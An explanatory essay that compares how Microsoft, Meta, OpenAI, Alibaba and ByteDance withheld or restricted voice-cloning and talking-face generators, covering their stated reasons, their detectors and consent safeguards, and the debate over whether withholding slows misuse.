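Between January 2023 and February 2025, Microsoft and four other companies showed five more convincing voice or face generators without releasing the models to the public. Three of them copy voices. Microsoft's VALL-E needs a three-second sample, Meta's Voicebox two seconds and OpenAI's Voice Engine fifteen. The other two, Alibaba's EMO and ByteDance's OmniHuman-1, animate pictures as VASA-1 does. Only Meta and OpenAI gave the risk of misuse as their reason for withholding the models.

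| | Published | Held back | Reason given | Condition for release | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VALL-E (January 2023) | Paper, audio samples | Model | None, though the paper names voice spoofing and impersonation as risks | Real-world use "should include" speaker approval and a detector | Several research successors; "no plans" to release VALL-E 2 as of July 2026 |
| Voicebox (June 2023) | Paper, audio samples | Model and code | Risk of misuse | None | Successor had a public demo from December 2023, gone by February 2026 |
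| EMO (February 2024) | Paper, sample clips | Code and weights | None | None | Paid service on Alibaba Cloud |
| Voice Engine (March 2024) | Partners' examples; later a short account of the method | Voice cloning, except for selected partners | Risk of misuse, especially in an election year | Speaker verification and a list of blocked voices | Eligible customers can clone a consenting speaker, though OpenAI does not name the model |
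| VASA-1 (April 2024) | Paper, sample clips | Code, weights, demo and API | Impersonation | Certainty of responsible use under "proper regulations" | Azure customers can use it; custom faces need approval |
| OmniHuman-1 (February 2025) | Paper, sample clips | Any service or download | None | None | Still no service or download on its page in October 2025 |

### Voicebox and its detector

Meta said in *Introducing Voicebox* (2023) that it was withholding the model and code "because of the potential risks of misuse". The Independent noted that the company did not name a specific harm. Microsoft was more specific about VASA-1, naming impersonation as a possible harm.

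Nothing Meta published supports The Stack's report that the company would wait until synthetic speech was easier to detect before releasing Voicebox. In its announcement, Meta said only that the model was not available "at this time", and the research paper, *Voicebox* (2023), sets no condition for release in its discussion of misuse. The researchers mention, as future work, training the model to leave a hidden fingerprint in its speech, but Meta did not promise to release Voicebox once that work was done. Microsoft was more specific, since it set a condition, though a vague one.

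Meta had already built a detector for Voicebox's speech, which it called "highly effective". Voicebox fills gaps in a recording with speech that matches a given text and the surrounding voice. To test detection, the researchers blanked out 30, 50 or 90% of the speech sounds in real recordings and had Voicebox fill the gaps. They then trained a network to tell the results from the untouched originals, and it scored 100%.

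The network probably got its perfect score by recognising traces of the vocoder, the program that turns a model's output into sound. It could also easily tell untouched recordings from real speech that had merely passed through the vocoder, and a forger could use a different one. When the researchers put the real speech through the same vocoder to make the comparison fair, accuracy fell to 90.7% for recordings with 90% of the speech replaced, and to 70.4% for those with 30% replaced, where guessing would score about 50%. A forger would make small edits to change a few words in a genuine interview. The researchers think much of the drop came from crudely averaging the verdict over a whole clip that was mostly real, so a better detector may be possible.

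Six months later the public could try Voicebox's successor, Audiobox. According to Meta's *Audiobox* (2023), the system put an inaudible watermark in everything it generated, much as the Voicebox researchers had planned. Anyone who wanted to add a voice to the demo had to read out a prompt that kept changing, which made it hard to use a recording of somebody else. Meta gave the model itself only to selected researchers. VentureBeat reported that the demo barred commercial use and was closed to people in Illinois and Texas, where state law prohibits the kind of audio collection it involved. These laws limited the release to protect the voices of people being recorded, whereas Microsoft's "proper regulations" presumably had more to do with the fakes a model can generate.

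### Voice Engine and the election year

Journalists guessed that concern about elections was behind Microsoft's caution. OpenAI had stated that concern openly eighteen days before Microsoft presented VASA-1, writing in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) that the risks of imitating people's voices were "especially top of mind in an election year". Fortune (2024) reported OpenAI's announcement alongside a recent example, robocalls faking President Biden's voice that had reached thousands of New Hampshire voters just before the state's primary.

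OpenAI had been testing voice cloning with a small group of partners since late 2023. The partners had to obtain the original speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and they could not let their own users create voices. OpenAI watermarked the output and monitored its use. The tests also produced some evidence of benefit, which Microsoft lacked for VASA-1 in 2024. Doctors at the health system Lifespan used audio from a school project to recreate the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. This use depends on copying a particular person's voice, though one case does not show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

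OpenAI wanted any wide release to include a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice and a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people. It did not promise a release even if both safeguards were in place. Outsiders can find out whether a company has these safeguards, so they are a better test than whether Microsoft is certain.

OpenAI kept the public from using Voice Engine to copy a voice of their choice, but it did release the model with preset voices made with professional actors. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that the model had powered ChatGPT's spoken replies since September 2023 and a speech API since November of that year. It was therefore already in daily use when OpenAI announced the cloning feature. Microsoft later made almost the same distinction for VASA-1, between stock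 faces and custom ones.

By December 2025, OpenAI also offered voice cloning as a product. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access to "Custom Voices", still for eligible customers only. Neither that post nor OpenAI's October 2026 guide for developers says whether Voice Engine powers the feature. According to the guide, the speaker must read a fixed consent phrase, and OpenAI rejects the request if the consent recording and the voice sample come from different people. This consent check is a version of the first safeguard from 2024. The guide does not mention a no-go list.

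A fixed phrase is also easier to fake than the changing prompts in Meta's demo. Someone who had already cloned a victim's voice with another tool could use that tool to generate the consent phrase and upload it, unless OpenAI also checks the recording for synthetic speech, which the guide does not discuss. They would gain little except perhaps a better copy of the voice, so the weakness matters most if OpenAI's voices are clearly more convincing than those available elsewhere.

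### Cases where others supplied the reason

VALL-E is harder to classify. In *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported that listeners scored its copies 4.38 on a 1-to-5 scale for similarity to the target speaker, against 4.5 for real recordings and 3.45 for an older system called YourTTS. They warned that people could use the model to fool voice-identification systems or impersonate someone. They wrote that it was possible to build a detector and that they would follow Microsoft's AI principles in developing the models further. In that passage, they did not give these dangers as the reason outsiders could not have the model.

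Live Science's *AI speech generator 'reaches human parity'* said that Microsoft would not release VALL-E 2, the successor to VALL-E, because of potential misuse. On Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* page, a list of good uses and a remark about voice quality separate the sentence about having no plans for public access from the one about misuse. It is reasonable to suspect a connection, but Microsoft did not state one. The page is also weak evidence of what Microsoft has done since, because the VASA-1 page still said there were no plans for a product after customers had one.

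Microsoft wrote that real-world use of VALL-E should include a procedure to ensure that speakers approve the use of their voice and a model that detects synthetic speech. These conditions are much more practical than the one it set for VASA-1, and close to the consent rule it later adopted for custom photo avatars. If Microsoft had set the same conditions for VASA-1 in 2024, it could have explained the later launch more easily.

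ByteDance gave no safety reason for withholding OmniHuman-1. On the project page, Lin, Jiang and colleagues write that they offer no services or downloads anywhere, and they warn readers about fraudulent information, presumably from people claiming to provide the system. They also promise updates. In their ethics note, they address the source of the pictures and sounds and offer to delete any that cause concern. They based the page's template on VASA-1's and reused some of its test audio, but did not adopt Microsoft's statement about responsible release. Dataconomy (2025) nevertheless wrote that ByteDance had held the model back "likely due to these concerns", meaning deepfakes and identity theft. That may be right, but a company can also withhold a model because it is unfinished, expensive to run or worth selling later.

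Alibaba's talking-face generator, EMO, suggests that VASA-1 could be sold later. *EMO* (2024) discusses neither misuse nor release in its method, results or conclusion. About two months after the paper appeared, and ten days after Microsoft presented VASA-1, TechNode (2024) reported that EMO was available in Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen app. Users could upload a portrait and pick from more than 80 templates, including hit songs, but could not yet supply their own audio. Alibaba Cloud has since offered EMO as a paid service that takes a portrait and an audio file.

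The template rule prevented much of the harm people feared from VASA-1, whether or not Alibaba intended it to. A user could make a neighbour's photo sing a pop song but not confess to a crime. EMO was also far too slow to impersonate anyone on a live call. Its developers reported that it took about 15 seconds to generate 12 frames, or less than one frame per second, whereas VASA-1 streamed 40 frames per second. They do not say what hardware they used, but no plausible difference in hardware would close a fiftyfold gap on its own. Microsoft therefore had a somewhat stronger reason for caution than Alibaba, even though the two systems looked similar in demonstrations.

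### How much time does withholding buy?

Of the five developers, OpenAI said most about how society could prepare while a model is held back, and suggested four steps:

- banks should stop using voices to verify customers;
- policymakers should look at protecting people's voices;
- the public should learn what AI can fake;
- companies should speed up work on tracing where audio and video come from.

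These recommendations had no deadlines, and OpenAI did not make its own release depend on them. But publishing them made the announcement useful to people who would never use Voice Engine. A bank that learns that 15 seconds of audio is enough to copy a customer's voice has a reason to change its security checks. Microsoft's statement on VASA-1 gave no comparable advice to groups such as employers who interview by video.

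More than a year after the announcement, BGR still favoured holding Voice Engine back and called its cloning feature "incredibly scary" to release. But people could already clone voices with other tools. Fortune reported in March 2024 that several startups sold the technology, some of them to the public. OpenAI had Voice Engine in late 2022 and kept its cloning feature private throughout 2023, yet somebody still faked Biden's voice. By 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, let customers clone a voice from a clip of up to two minutes. OpenAI's restraint may have kept an especially good or cheap tool from fraudsters, but it could not stop them from cloning voices.

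Kevin Surace objected to regulating VASA-1 because too much of the field was open source. His objection also applies to withholding a generator, and it is stronger when the method has been published. Within five months of the VALL-E paper, Meta's researchers had reimplemented the system for a speed test, and their version took 6.2 seconds to generate ten seconds of speech, compared with 10 seconds for the original. A speed test doesn't require a copy that speaks well, so this doesn't prove that they could match VALL-E's voices. They didn't need to, because their own model, Voicebox, was better. A speech recogniser misheard 1.9% of Voicebox's words, compared with 5.9% of VALL-E's.

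Microsoft's secrecy about the model thus did little to slow a rich competitor. But Meta also withheld its system, so neither company gave the public a voice cloner. Misuse depends on when ordinary people can use the technology, and a second laboratory's success brings that date forward only if the laboratory shares its work. In the case of VASA-1, a second laboratory did share its work, when JD Health released JoyVASA to everyone.

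How quickly others can follow also depends on the training data and existing models they need. EMO's developers started from the weights of Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, and added about 250 hours of internet video to two public collections. When they trained it on public collections alone, its FVD on one test set worsened from 67.66 to 102.78, still less than half SadTalker's 214.98. A university group could assemble data like that. OmniHuman-1 was trained on 18,700 hours of footage, according to Dataconomy, so its published method is less useful to a small team. The common claim that withholding a model is pointless once the paper is out is therefore more convincing for EMO, and for VASA-1 with its modest training needs, than for OmniHuman-1.

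The restricted products that followed Voice Engine and VASA-1 are better suited to preventing harm by customers who want to stay within the law. Sony AI's *Not My Voice* reports five recurring patterns in incidents with speech generators: copies of voice actors, consumer fraud, large-scale swatting (false emergency calls that send armed police to a victim's home), recreations of the dead, and fake audio of politicians. A consent check can stop a business from copying an actor's voice without asking, and it rules out recreating the dead, since they cannot record a statement. Fraudsters and swatters will use a service with no check.

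### Publicity and outside testing

Sceptics suspect that companies call a model dangerous in order to advertise it, and the headlines help explain why. Meta had referred mildly to potential risks, but TechRadar's headline, *Meta says its new speech-generating AI tool is too dangerous to release*, attributed to the company a boast it had not made. Live Science also used "too dangerous to release" for VALL-E 2, and The Register had called VASA-1 "too good to release". A company that withholds a model for honest reasons will get the same headlines, so they are weak evidence of motive.

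Alibaba made no public show of caution about EMO. According to TechNode, Alibaba Cloud still boasted that EMO had become one of the most popular AI models after OpenAI's video generator Sora, so striking clips were evidently enough to attract attention. OmniHuman-1 even got credit for caution that its developers had not claimed. If a company can get attention without a safety statement, the desire for attention is a poor explanation of why Microsoft and OpenAI wrote one.

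The complaint that withholding prevents independent testing has better support. Wang and colleagues at Microsoft could not measure how well AudioLM, Google's speech generator, preserved a speaker's voice because Google had not released it. Meta's team then left Microsoft's VALL-E out of its listening tests because the model was unavailable, and had to ask Microsoft's researchers for one of the missing similarity scores. Meta also withheld its own generator, Voicebox. Each company could report that it had beaten the last one, but outsiders could not compare the systems directly. The lack of access also hinders anyone trying to find out whether a detector works or how easily a safeguard breaks.

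EMO and OmniHuman-1 have the same drawback, and their developers claimed no safety benefit in return. A company can give selected outsiders access to a model without releasing its weights. When Meta announced Audiobox, it argued that no single organisation could solve AI's known problems, and invited speech researchers to apply for access and study its safety. OpenAI also gave outsiders access to Voice Engine, but the partners it named were mostly companies and health organisations building applications. They could test whether the tool was useful but had less reason to look for ways to abuse it, and they had to follow OpenAI's usage policies while testing. Microsoft announced neither kind of access to VASA-1 in April 2024.
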